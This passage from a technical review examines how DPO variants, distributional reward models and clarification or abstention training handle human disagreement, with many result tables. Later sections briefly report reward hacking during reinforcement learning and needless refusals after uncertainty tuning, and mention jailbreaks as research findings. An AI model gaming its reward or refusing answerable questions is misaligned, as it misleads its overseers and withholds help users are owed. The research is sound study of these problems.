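The six-to-four vote doesn't show whether the four people who chose the paragraph would also have accepted the list. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked about acceptability directly. They gave 20 Malaysian participants prompts about contested local matters, such as religion, language and work, with three AI-written responses to each prompt. Three people judged whether each response was acceptable, and they could accept any number of the responses to a prompt. To illustrate the problem, the paper uses the year of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when the Federation of Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

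On 85 of the 107 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to a majority of the three judges. On 23 prompts, more than one response was acceptable to all three. Keeping only the most accepted response would discard the others. Chua and colleagues conclude that aggregation hides valid alternatives.

The 79% figure is weaker evidence for that conclusion than it seems. Participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they rated, or 65%. If each rating had independently had a 65% chance of being an acceptance, about 80% of prompts would still have had at least two majority-supported responses. Generous ratings alone could therefore produce the figure, even if participants shared no view about which responses were valid. The written justifications offer some support for a shared view. For example, participants accepted a losing response about using Malay in a private company because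 it explained the tension between national language identity and business practice.

In 70% of cases, an individual participant accepted more than one response to the same prompt. If participants had been forced to choose one, their votes would not have included this information, so neither a soft label nor a full record of the votes could recover it. The team chose prompts likely to divide people, so the share may be lower for ordinary requests.

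Votes can also contain patterns that no single score can represent. Suppose people compare a list, a paragraph and a sample conversation. A third rank the list first, then the paragraph, then the conversation. Another third rank the paragraph first, then the conversation, then the list. The rest rank the conversation first, then the list, then the paragraph. The list beats the paragraph, the paragraph beats the conversation, and the conversation beats the list, each by two to one.

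Each of these results requires a reward gap of ln 2 (0.693), but the three gaps in such a cycle must add up to zero. The best compromise gives all three responses the same reward, which predicts a tie in every comparison. Dong and colleagues show that this problem affects DPO as well as reward models. They also prove that a model with a more detailed representation of responses can distinguish more pairs but may expose more of these cycles. In their experiments, the total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail.

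### Losses that treat dissent as error

Some DPO variants assume that each recorded preference has a fixed chance ε of being the wrong way round. Conservative DPO (cDPO), which Eric Mitchell proposed in 2023, uses

(1 − ε) L(A, B) + ε L(B, A)

This is label smoothing with two options. With ε = 0.1, the loss for a pair marked "A wins" is lowest when the model's implied probability of A winning is 0.9, which corresponds to a reward gap of 2.20. This target is the same whether the vote was six to four or unanimous. If a developer instead sets 1 − ε to the share of votes for A in each pair, the formula becomes the soft-label loss, which uses the minority votes as information.

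Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, go further and try to recover the loss that correct labels would have given. Their robust DPO (rDPO) uses

[(1 − ε) L(A, B) − ε L(B, A)] / (1 − 2ε)

Suppose the developer keeps all ten votes and sets ε to 0.4. The six votes for A contribute 0.6 × [0.6 L(A, B) − 0.4 L(B, A)], and the four votes for B contribute 0.4 × [0.6 L(B, A) − 0.4 L(A, B)]. The L(B, A) terms cancel, leaving 0.2 L(A, B), and dividing by 1 − 2ε gives L(A, B). This is the loss for a unanimous vote, so the best gap is again unbounded. The correction is right for a sum that four judges got wrong, but for the breakup question it removes the disagreement that the developer chose to record.

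The main tests fit the assumption that minority labels are errors. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large to continue film reviews in a positive tone, using a sentiment classifier to decide which continuation was better. They kept only pairs whose scores differed clearly, then flipped 40% of the labels at random, so every minority label was wrong by design. After 1,000 training steps, the average score was 0.99 with rDPO, 0.88 with DPO, 0.83 with cDPO and 0.82 with identity preference optimisation (IPO), a method with a bounded target. DPO on the clean labels also scored 0.99.

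Smoothing did better when the same team trained a separate reward model and then used reinforcement learning, raising the score from 0.78 to 0.87. The robust correction raised it to 0.94. But the theory implies that the corrected method, rDPO, needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as much data as DPO does with clean labels, or 25 times as much when ε is 0.4. Developers also rarely know ε and have to tune it.

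Later work keeps the same assumption. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (2024) proposes Dr. DPO, which weights pairs differently in training. *CompassDPO* (2026) compares these methods on safety data with up to 30% of the labels flipped at random. All of them got worse as more labels were flipped. DPO was highly sensitive, cDPO and rDPO declined more slowly, and Dr. DPO was the strongest of the older methods. The paper's own method, which limits conflicting and extreme updates, did best at every flip rate. This ranking may not hold for real votes, because people disagree more about some prompts than others, while random flips are spread evenly over the data.

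### A bounded target

With one-sided labels, the DPO loss keeps falling as h grows, whatever the value of β, so the penalty for moving away from the reference model has little effect. *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) explains that this problem motivated IPO, the alternative that Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues proposed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (2024) adds that a model trained with DPO may end up always making the same choice, partly because DPO has no separately trained reward model to restrain it.

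IPO rewards the model for the probability that its response would win a comparison, instead of for a Bradley–Terry score. Moving from a 60% chance of winning to certainty adds only 0.4, while the corresponding log-odds would grow without limit. For a recorded win, the loss is

(h − 1/(2τ))²

where τ sets the strength of the penalty, like β in DPO. With τ = 0.1, the target for h is 5, which multiplies the odds of A over B by e⁵, or 148.

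IPO's bounded target doesn't restore missing votes. If the dataset records only "A wins", IPO aims to raise the odds of A by a factor of 148, whether the vote was six to four or unanimous. If the developer keeps all ten votes from the six-to-four split, the average loss is 0.6(h − 5)² + 0.4(h + 5)², which is lowest at h = 1. The odds then rise by a factor of only 2.7, so a model that started with equal probabilities would give A a 73% share. IPO therefore sharpens this vote much less than DPO does at β = 0.1, but only if the dataset keeps the individual votes.

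The target is also relative to the reference model. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) points out that the margin must be large enough to overcome the reference model's existing preference. If that model makes B a thousand times as likely as A, raising A's odds against B by a factor of 148 still leaves B about seven times as likely. The loss controls only the ratio between the two responses, so both could lose probability to a third response that nobody judged.

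*How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) derives the policy that IPO would learn from known preference probabilities, and finds that this policy depends on both the reference model and how the developer sampled the responses for comparison. A developer who samples responses from a different source can therefore get a different policy from the same people's preferences.

### Using the vote share to set the strength of training

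*Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) introduces geometric DPO (GDPO), which gives divided pairs less influence. Its loss is

−log σ(β(2p − 1)h)

where p is the share of votes for A. The factor 2p − 1 is 1 for a unanimous vote, 0.2 for six to four and 0 for an even split, which GDPO ignores. When training starts, the soft-label version of cDPO and GDPO both weight the six-to-four pair at 0.1, compared with 0.5 under DPO with the majority label. The soft-label loss stops pushing when the implied chance of A winning reaches 0.6. GDPO has no such stopping point, so it uses the vote share to decide how hard to train, but not to decide how often the model should produce each response.

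The table shows where each loss is lowest for the six-to-four comparison, with β or τ set to 0.1.

| Loss and labels | Odds of A over B multiplied by | Treatment of the four votes for B |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, "A wins" | No limit | Missing from the data |
| DPO, all ten votes | 58 | Information |
| cDPO, "A wins", ε = 0.1 | 3.5 billion | Missing, with a general allowance for error |
| rDPO, all ten votes, ε = 0.4 | No limit | Error |
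| IPO, "A wins" | 148 | Missing from the data |
| IPO, all ten votes | 2.7 | Information |
| GDPO, soft label of 0.6 | No limit | A reason to train more weakly |

The tests of GDPO used PaLM 2, a family of Google models. A large version supplied the soft labels, a small version learned from them, and the large version judged the results. Except in the second row, the table gives the percentage of comparisons won against responses from the large model. DPO used a single winner for each pair, and cDPO used the soft labels.

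| Task | DPO | cDPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday plans | 83.2 | 76.0 | 85.5 |
| Everyday plans, against GPT-4 | 66.2 | 35.7 | 72.4 |
| Helpful conversation | 86.2 | 83.3 | 88.9 |
| Summaries of Reddit posts | 16.9 | 17.2 | 19.3 |

On the everyday plans, cDPO was the best on average at predicting which of two responses the AI rater would prefer, but it won the fewest comparisons. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between modelling preferences and writing good text. A loss that matches the votes doesn't necessarily make the best response the most probable one. The researchers sampled at temperature 0, so each model always gave its most probable response and could not benefit from keeping a useful spread of answers.

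The soft labels also came from an AI rater, and the researchers left real votes to future work. The rater's confidence in its choice was at least 95% on most pairs in the original datasets, so they built new pairs with more even labels. Zhang and colleagues' results suggest that an AI rater may miss human disagreement. On MultiPref, a model acting as judge picked a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed (73.1%). GDPO's gains show that an AI rater's confidence is useful for weighting pairs, but they are weak evidence about what a model would learn from ten people's votes.

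## Reward models that predict a spread of scores

A vote share doesn't record how strongly people prefer one response to another. Suppose ten people compare two responses that give breakup advice, one written as a list and the other as a paragraph, and split five to five. All ten may find the two about equally good, or five may find the list far more useful while the other five find it cold and much prefer the paragraph. The Bradley–Terry model gives both cases a reward gap of zero, so a developer who trains on that reward can't tell whether people were indifferent or disagreed strongly. Some reward models therefore predict a range of scores for each response.

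### Hidden context

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) traces the problem to hidden context, which is anything that affects a judge's choice but isn't given to the reward model as input. It may be the judge's identity, the criterion the judge applied or a lapse of attention.

In their example, a company trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from students. Most come from high-income families and prefer other content to information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The chatbot then offers less of this information, which helps most users slightly but badly hurts those who need the grant. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the information lowers usefulness by 1 point for 80% of users and raises it by 10 points for the other 20%. Average usefulness rises by 1.2 points, but users vote four to one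 against the information, and the Bradley–Terry model gives it a reward 1.39 lower than the alternative.

Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data on randomly chosen pairs, Bradley–Terry training ranks responses by their Borda count. A response's Borda count is the average chance that people prefer it to another response, so it measures how often the response wins but not by how much. Judges can also gain influence by misreporting their preferences.

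Their remedy is to train the reward model to predict a distribution of scores for each response. They tested it on a dataset in which some judges had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, without giving the model the criterion behind each choice. The model detected the hidden criterion and showed uncertainty where the two aims conflicted.

### A mean and a spread for each response

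A common version gives each response a normal distribution with a mean m and a standard deviation s, the square root of the variance. If the scores of A and B are independent draws from their distributions, then

P(A beats B) = Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A five-to-five vote requires only that the means be equal, so it says nothing about the spread. Comparisons with other responses can help. In this invented case, A and B have the same mean and spread, and a third response, C, has a mean 1 point lower and a spread of 0.1.

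| Situation | Spread of A and B | A beats B | A beats C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifference | 0.1 | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| Dispute | 2 | 50% | 69% |

When people dispute the value of A, some dislike it enough to choose the mediocre C.

The assumption that the scores are independent can fail because the same people judge both responses. Suppose strict judges give the list 3 and the paragraph 2, while an equal number of generous judges give them 5 and 4. Everyone prefers the list, but if the model draws the two scores separately, the list wins in only three of the four equally likely combinations, or 75% of the time. The model would therefore mispredict the vote even if it described each response's ratings perfectly, and to fit the vote it would have to understate the spread of ratings.

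### What votes leave open, and how anchors help

Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, prove that pairwise votes can't fully determine the means and spreads. Adding the same number to every mean leaves every predicted vote unchanged, and so does multiplying every mean and spread by the same positive number. For example, if responses A and B have means of 1 and 0 and spreads of 0.5 each, A has a 92% chance of winning. A has the same chance if the means are 10 and 0 and the spreads are 5.

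Judges compare only responses to the same prompt, so the multiplier could differ from prompt to prompt. The predicted spreads for a breakup question and an arithmetic problem may therefore not be on a common scale. If a prompt has only two responses, its votes can't separate the gap from the spread. A six-to-four split fits a gap of 0.25 with a combined spread of 1 as well as a gap of 2.5 with a combined spread of 10, so the model has to infer from other prompts which pair is right.

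Fang and colleagues solve this by adding two anchors, which are fixed quality thresholds τ₁ and τ₂. Each response gets a label for whether its score passes each threshold, which amounts to rating it bad, normal or good. If q₁ and q₂ are the probabilities of passing, and z₁ and z₂ are the points where Φ equals q₁ and q₂, then

s = (τ₂ − τ₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

m = τ₁ + s z₁

Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 2. If 84% of readers place a response above the low threshold and 16% place it above the high one, the mean is 1 and the spread is about 1. If the shares are 60% and 40%, the mean is still 1 but the spread is about 4.

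### How well the anchored model works

Fang and colleagues used preference datasets that lack such labels, so they generated the labels with an existing reward model, Skywork, or with a DeepSeek language model as judge. They set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of the scores. Each source gave a response only one score, so the labels don't record what share of readers would rate it good. The learned spread may partly reflect how hard it is to predict the judge's rating from the text, rather than how much people would disagree. The team also discarded every pair with an even split, the case that a single score handles worst.

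In a simulation with labels drawn from known score distributions, the anchored model recovered both the means and the spreads. For real text, they trained on split votes from four datasets: MultiPref, HelpSteer2, HelpSteer3 and PersonalLLM. The PersonalLLM votes came from ten reward models, not people. The table gives the accuracy of models based on Llama 3.2 1B on RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model prefers the better of two responses.

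| Training data | Bradley–Terry, majority labels | Bradley–Terry, soft labels | Mean and spread | With Skywork anchors | With DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 58.6% | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 58.6% |
| HelpSteer2 | 73.5% | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer3 | 64.8% | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 71.5% |
| PersonalLLM | 68.6% | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

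Without anchors, the model that predicts a spread did worse than the soft-label Bradley–Terry model on three of the four datasets. With Skywork anchors, it was the most accurate on all four, but its lead was large only on MultiPref, where two of the other models did worse than guessing. On PPE Preference, which tests agreement with human choices, the best anchored version of this small model never led the best alternative by more than 1.2 percentage points.

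The gains may come from the judge's knowledge rather than from predicting a spread. The judge, Skywork, scores 93.1% on RewardBench, and its anchor labels pass on some of that ability. No baseline used the anchor labels without also predicting a spread, so the experiment can't separate the two explanations.

### Scores with more than one peak

A normal distribution has one peak, so it fits poorly when readers split into two opposing groups. If half of readers give a list 1 out of 5 and the other half give it 5, a normal curve fitted to their scores peaks at 3, which nobody gave.

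*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) instead gives each possible rating its own probability, which it takes from the language model's existing output layer. The probability of a preference is

P(A beats B) = Σ P(A = j) × P(B < j)

with the sum running over the ratings j. If everyone gives the paragraph 3, the divisive list wins half the time.

This formula counts a tie as a win for neither response, so it can make indifference between two responses look like disagreement about how good they are. Suppose ten judges find two responses equally good and split five to five at random. If the model predicted a score of 3 with certainty for both responses, neither would have any chance of beating the other, and the loss on the ten votes would be infinite. The loss is lowest when ties are impossible and each response wins half the time, as when the model predicts an even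 chance of 1 or 5 for one response and a certain score of 3 for the other.

The method can also train on labels of good, normal or bad, which tie the ratings to absolute quality much as anchors do. Across three benchmarks, the 32-billion-parameter version averaged 68.5 without these labels and 68.9 with them, while GPT-4o averaged 66.2. The paper claims that its distributions can capture disagreement between annotators, but these benchmarks only test whether a model picks the better response.

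Wang, He and colleagues (2026) test that kind of claim directly in *Diffusion Reward Models*. Their model processes the prompt and response with a fixed language model, then turns random noise into a score through a series of small corrections. Repeating this 32 times gives a sample of scores whose distribution can have any number of peaks.

They compared the samples with repeated human ratings from HelpSteer2, on a scale from 0 to 4, and counted how often the model's scores fell into separate groups.

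| Human ratings of the response | Helpfulness: model predicts separate groups | Correctness: model predicts separate groups |
|---|---|---|
| Differ by at most 1 point | 37.6% | 37.6% |
| Differ by at least 2 points | 55.5% | 54.7% |
| Include both low and high ratings | 63.2% | 62.0% |

The predicted peaks loosely track human disagreement. About 43% of responses had helpfulness ratings that differed by at least 2 points. If the table reflects the same mix of responses, that share is about 53% when the model predicts separate peaks and 35% when it doesn't.

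The diffusion model's predicted distributions were also closer to the human ratings of helpfulness than those of a baseline that gave every response the same overall distribution. The average distance a rating would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the human one (the Wasserstein distance) was 0.80 points for the diffusion model and 1.03 for the baseline. For correctness, the diffusion model was better on this measure, but the baseline was better on two others. None of the baselines predicted a separate spread for each response, so the test doesn't show that diffusion describes disagreement better than a mean and a variance would.

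### Using the spread to choose and train

A developer can use the spread to decide when not to trust the reward model. On a test of picking the more helpful of two responses, Wang, He and colleagues raised accuracy from 80.8% to 88.1% by setting aside the 30% of pairs where the model was least certain. People could judge those pairs instead.

When the model has to choose every time, the developer can penalize the spread by using m − ks as the score. With k = 0.4, Wang, He and colleagues improved the choice among three candidate responses only slightly, from 68.2% to 68.6% for helpfulness and from 62.5% to 62.8% for harmlessness.

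Another option is to optimise a low quantile, such as the score that a response exceeds 90% of the time. For a normal distribution, this is m − 1.28s, which is the same rule with a larger penalty. The two rules differ when the distribution has several peaks. If half of readers rate a list 1 and half rate it 5, the mean is 3 and the spread is 2. With k = 0.4, the penalised score is 2.2, but the 10% quantile is 1.

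Fang and colleagues found that ranking candidates by lower quantiles selected better responses. When they trained a language model with reinforcement learning, their anchored reward models gave steady results. The majority-label and unanchored mean-and-spread models soon led to reward hacking, in which the trained model earns high rewards without giving better answers. But both tests measured quality with another reward model that gives a single score, so they can't show whether caution removes answers that some readers would love.

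Caution is most clearly justified when a bad outcome is dangerous. Some jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, work by making helpfulness conflict with harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues found that penalising the spread of predicted scores greatly reduced how often their reward model preferred the jailbroken response. The judges who supplied its training data had disagreed about such responses because they applied different criteria, and avoiding the disputed response was the right choice.

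### Discounting rewards outside language models

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides the estimated value of an action by a term that grows with uncertainty:

adjusted value = μ / (1 + λ(ασ_m + βσ_h))

Here μ is the average estimate from several value models, σ_m is the disagreement between them, and σ_h is the disagreement between annotators. The constants λ, α and β set how strongly each kind of uncertainty counts.

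The experiments don't involve language models or text. In the main one, a program moves through a grid of up to 10 by 10 squares, with a goal worth 10 points and traps that wrongly give 4. Others use simulated walking and hopping robots. Three artificial annotators supply the feedback, so the experiments don't include human disagreement.

On the largest grid, discounting cut trap visits over the last 100 episodes by 93.6%, from about 4,290 to 274. Another table in the paper lists only 10 visits for the same method and grid size, with no explanation for the difference. Average reward fell from 165.9 to 1.2. Singha explains that the reward is low by design because the program avoids the high-reward traps. But the goal alone carried a reward of 10, so an average of 1.2 suggests that the program often failed to reach it, perhaps because it was avoiding risk.

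The formula would also need to change for reward models trained on votes. Suppose the adjusted value is m / (1 + 0.5s), where m is the mean and s is the spread. A list with a mean of 3 and a spread of 2 gets 1.5, so it loses to a paragraph with a mean of 2 and no spread, which gets 2. Subtracting 4 from both means changes no predicted vote, but the list now wins, with −0.5 against the paragraph's −2. Subtracting a penalty for spread instead of dividing avoids this problem.

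### Bland answers and unused distributions

A penalty for spread can favour bland answers when people have good reasons to disagree. In this invented example, two equal groups of readers give scores out of 10 to three responses to the breakup question.

| Response | Group 1 | Group 2 | Mean | Spread | Mean − 0.4 × spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detailed list | 9 | 4 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Personal paragraph | 4 | 9 | 6.5 | 2.5 | 5.5 |
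| General advice to give it time | 6 | 6 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 |

The penalty selects the general advice, which is nobody's favourite. A low quantile does the same.

Singha responds to concerns about excess caution by saying that developers can tune the trade-off. This helps if they can tune it separately for different requests. A single setting would either tolerate disputed answers about disciplining a pet or suppress good advice about a breakup, because a spread doesn't show why people disagree. Fang and colleagues argue that penalising uncertainty makes selection more reliable, which is a good reason to use a penalty when the spread comes from the reward model's own errors.

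Without a penalty for spread, standard reinforcement learning maximises expected reward, which depends only on each response's mean score. Two reward models with the same means and different spreads therefore have the same optimal policy. Predicting the spread can even make the policy more one-sided. The Bradley–Terry model represents a six-to-four vote with a small reward gap, whereas a mean-and-spread model can explain the same vote with a large gap between the means and a large spread. If training then ignores the spread, the larger gap pushes the language model further towards the majority's choice.

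Proponents can reply that modelling the whole distribution may give a more accurate mean. Wang, He and colleagues use the mean as their standard reward. A language model they trained with it scored 74.8 on MT-Bench, compared with 73.6 and 71.5 for two models trained with different single-score reward models. These scores support the reply, although the lead over the better alternative is small. They aren't evidence that training used disagreement.

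A developer could instead keep several answers or train several policies. In the example above, giving the list to group 1 and the paragraph to group 2 would earn a 9 from everyone. Fang and colleagues describe separate research that uses annotator information, such as demographics or group membership, to learn a reward function for each group or person. A distribution for each response can't replace that information. The list and the paragraph have identical distributions in the table, and these would be the same if one half of readers loved both answers and the other half disliked both. To find a pair of answers that serves everyone, the developer has to record which judge gave which rating.

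## Training models to say that a task is uncertain

A developer can also train a model to express uncertainty in the response itself. The model can ask a question, give several readings, hedge or decline to answer. Which of these helps depends on the source of the uncertainty.

| Request | Source of uncertainty | Useful response | Unhelpful response |
|---|---|---|---|
| When did the series end? (It has a British and an American version) | Unclear request | Ask which version, or give both dates | "I don't know" |
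| When did the village get its station? | Missing knowledge | Admit ignorance, or give a year with low confidence | "Which station do you mean?" |
| Suggest a name for my cat | Many good answers | Suggest one or more names | "I may be wrong, but Biscuit" |

If a request has only two readings, answering both saves the user a turn. When there are many readings, answering them all is impractical, and a clarifying question works better.

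### Finding the questions a model sees as ambiguous

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Language Models to Explicitly Handle Ambiguity*, train models to ask for clarification. Their method, Alignment with Perceived Ambiguity (APA), uses about 10,000 AmbigQA questions that people had labelled as ambiguous or clear. It has four steps:

- The model answers every question. The developer keeps the clear questions it gets right and passes its failures to the next step.
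- The model rewrites each failed question to be more specific. If the average token entropy of the rewritten question is more than 0.1 lower than that of the original, the method treats the original as ambiguous, whatever its label.
- The developer pairs each ambiguous question with a request for clarification. This is either one of three fixed phrases or a request that the model writes about the missing detail.
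- The developer fine-tunes the model on equal numbers of these requests and correctly answered questions.

In one example, the model rewrites "How many pages in a brave new world?" to specify the 1932 edition by Aldous Huxley, and the resulting request is about which edition the user means. The method measures entropy over the words of the question, so it doesn't need repeated sampling. But extra detail can make a sentence easier to predict without resolving any ambiguity.

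The method depends on the model's knowledge. A model with information about only one "national championship" won't treat a question about it as ambiguous. Training on questions that the model itself classed as ambiguous worked better than training on randomly chosen questions that people had labelled ambiguous, with scores of 75.7 and 72.1 for handling ambiguous questions on one test set. Training on the labelled questions with the smallest entropy drops gave a score of only 70.3, perhaps because it taught the model to request clarification of questions that it had treated as clear.

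The table gives results for Llama 2 7B on trivia questions that GPT-4o made vague and on questions whose answers depend on location. Both scores run from 0 to 100 and fall when the model asks needlessly or fails to ask.

| Method | Trivia, clear | Trivia, ambiguous | Location, clear | Location, ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 47.7 | 0.0 | 30.4 | 0.0 |
| Prompt that says to flag ambiguity | 27.2 | 68.1 | 7.3 | 32.4 |
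| SFT on all labelled questions | 58.1 | 71.3 | 37.7 | 41.5 |
| APA, fixed requests | 63.0 | 75.5 | 40.0 | 41.9 |
| APA, written requests | 59.3 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 43.1 |

The prompt made the model flag too many clear questions. APA with less than a third of the examples did better than SFT with all of them. Of the trained models, those trained with APA were also the least likely to ask for clarification of clear questions they had answered correctly before training.

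The scoring has two weaknesses. Kim and colleagues detect a request for clarification by looking for words such as "ambiguous", "unclear", "not sure" and "doubt", so a stock phrase always counts as one but "Which edition do you mean?" does not. When checking three of their test sets, they also define an ambiguous question as one with multiple valid answers. By that definition, a request for an example of a desert animal is ambiguous and the model should ask for clarification, which would only annoy the user.

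### Learning when a question is worth asking

Asking a question takes the user's time, so it is worthwhile only when the answer is likely to change the response. Suppose a correct response scores 1 point and each question subtracts 0.1. If two readings are equally likely, asking scores 0.9 and guessing scores 0.5 on average. If one reading is 95% likely, guessing that reading scores 0.95 on average, which is better than asking.

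Reinforcement learning can teach this trade-off by letting the model talk to a simulated user. In *When and What to Ask* (2026), the simulated user reveals missing details only when the model asks for them. Training rewards correct answers and questions about items on a checklist of missing details, and it penalises answering too early. *SpeakRL* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning raised task success from 25.6% to 46.2% on MultiWOZ, a set of service dialogues, and shortened conversations.

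Knowing when to ask and knowing what to ask seem to need separate rewards. *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (2026) uses a bonus for the decision to ask and a second reward for how much information the question brings in. A model trained without either reward asked about only 8.7% of ambiguous queries and 3.5% of clear ones. Removing only the bonus also made the model ask much less often and roughly doubled the share of questions that failed. In most failures, the model either answered its own question or restated the query without asking anything.

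Without such training, asking questions can slightly reduce a model's accuracy. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) tests whether a model can work out which object a user is referring to. An ordinary instruction-tuned model was right 78.2% of the time when it could ask questions, compared with 79.2% when it always answered directly. Most of its questions were offers of further help, such as adding an item to the cart. After SFT, the model asked the right number of questions in 89.1% of the cases that needed two questions but only 66.7% of those that needed three. One reinforcement learning method did better overall by learning to keep asking while more than one candidate object remained. That rule suits tasks with a short list of candidates, which a request for breakup advice doesn't have.

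*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) removes details from requests and measures how much of the lost value a model recovers by asking questions. Training produced large gains, but both trained models asked too few questions when allowed to decide when to stop. A model trained with impatient simulated users recovered 65.9% of the lost value when it had to ask a fixed number of questions and 57.7% when it could choose when to stop.

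How often a model asks questions is a poor measure of how useful its questions are. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) found that, in 100 office-task sessions per model, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, far more often than Claude. GPT-5.2 completed 3% of the tasks, while Claude completed 11%. Differences in general ability could explain that gap, so the result doesn't show that asking questions did harm.

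### Admitting ignorance without losing ordinary answers

Developers want a model to decline questions it lacks the knowledge to answer, but training it to do so can also make it decline questions it could answer.

In *Know the Unknown*, Li, Tang and Yang (2024) study this problem with questions that a model must answer using only a supplied passage. If the passage doesn't contain the answer, the correct response is "Not Provided". They made 3,320 unanswerable cases by pairing questions with closely related but wrong passages. For instance, a question about the discovery of the photoelectric effect in 1887 might come with a passage about the 1905 theory of the effect.

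The US-Tuning method has two stages. The first trains the model to label passages as "Sufficient" or "Insufficient". The second uses 300 answerable questions to restore ordinary answering. The table gives the percentage of correct responses to answerable and unanswerable questions. It also includes a version of US-Tuning that replaces the second stage with ordinary question-answering data.

| Training | Llama 2, answerable | Llama 2, unanswerable | Mistral, answerable | Mistral, unanswerable | Gemma 2, answerable | Gemma 2, unanswerable |
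|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.3 | 58.3 | 85.1 | 63.0 | 86.1 | 74.1 |
| First stage only | 52.4 | 84.4 | 77.5 | 75.8 | 76.1 | 86.2 |
| First stage, then ordinary questions | 77.0 | 20.9 | 87.1 | 52.4 | 91.3 | 20.8 |
| US-Tuning | 79.7 | 93.0 | 87.3 | 75.3 | 87.6 | 81.2 |

Llama 2's score on answerable questions fell by nearly 27 points after the first stage. Ordinary training then recovered most of those points but left the model far worse at declining to answer than it had been at the start. Li and colleagues explain that when every training question has an answer, the instruction to write "Not Provided" never affects the response in the training data, so the model learns to ignore it. US-Tuning therefore adds instructions that do change the response, such as a required tense or length. GPT-4 checks and rewrites each training answer until it follows all of them.

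This nearly removes the trade-off for the three models in the table, but some needless caution remains. On answerable questions, Llama 2's wrong answers fell from 8.5% to 1.4%, while its needless refusals rose from 12.2% to 18.9%. The trade-off was larger for Gemma 3 12B, whose score rose from 57.4% to 79.9% on unanswerable questions but fell from 94.2% to 84.7% on answerable ones.

A missing passage is also easier to define than missing knowledge, because the developer knows what the passage contains but has to estimate what the model learned in pretraining. When Li and colleagues tested the tuned Llama 2 without passages, it improved on all three benchmarks, but on most of them it improved less than methods built for that setting.

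### Cutting doubtful claims or flagging them

Long responses often mix familiar facts with doubtful ones, so declining the whole request would waste the familiar part. Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, therefore score individual claims in the training responses. For each token in a claim, they look at the alternatives the model considered likely and compute

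token score = probability of alternatives with the same meaning / probability of alternatives that either agree or contradict

A claim's uncertainty is 1 minus the product of its token scores. Suppose a response says that Paris has 2 million people, and the model gives "2" a probability of 0.3, contradictory figures 0.5 and unrelated wording 0.2. The score for "2" leaves out the unrelated wording, so it is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.5), or 0.375. If every other token scores 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.625. Leaving out unrelated wording avoids one weakness of ordinary token entropy.

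The method labels the most uncertain quarter of claims as unfamiliar. In the first variant, UNIT-cut, another model rewrites each training response without its unfamiliar claims. The second, UNIT-ref, keeps the original response and adds a closing reflection that lists the unfamiliar claims. Wu and colleagues score only responses to requests for information, because the uncertainty measure can fail on reasoning and creative writing.

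Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 14B were fine-tuned on long-form answers, with or without the LIMA dataset, then asked to write biographies. Truthfulness is the percentage of claims that a fact-checking system confirmed. Informativeness is the percentage of comparisons won against a LIMA-trained model, counting a tie as half a win. The scores for UNIT-ref exclude the reflection.

| Model and training data | Ordinary SFT: true / informative | UNIT-cut: true / informative | UNIT-ref: true / informative |
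|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, long-form answers | 50.2 / 15.6 | 70.5 / 10.0 | 49.8 / 15.8 |
| Llama, with LIMA added | 46.8 / 26.3 | 64.3 / 12.8 | 45.9 / 24.2 |
| Qwen, long-form answers | 49.6 / 47.5 | 54.4 / 39.7 | 44.9 / 36.0 |
| Qwen, with LIMA added | 44.6 / 36.3 | 49.9 / 44.7 | 46.9 / 43.4 |

UNIT-cut raised truthfulness in all 32 comparisons across two kinds of test prompt. Llama became less informative in all 16 of its comparisons, and Qwen in five of its 16. UNIT-ref had no statistically significant effect on truthfulness or informativeness overall, although Qwen scored lower on both in the third row.

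The value of UNIT-ref therefore depends on whether its reflections flag the right claims. Wu and colleagues averaged the percentage of uncertain claims that the model flagged and the percentage of certain claims that it left alone, so 50% is no better than chance. The models scored 57% to 72%, which shows that they learned something about their own uncertainty. When the team compared the flags with actual errors instead, the scores fell to between 50% and 55%. A score of 55% could mean that the model flags 30% of its false claims and 20% of its true ones, in which case a reader who checked only the flagged claims would miss 70% of the false ones.

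Even with the best possible cutoff, the uncertainty scores themselves reached only 57% to 66% at identifying errors. Training the reflection better can't overcome that limit, because a model can be confident in a wrong answer.

### Stating confidence in numbers or words

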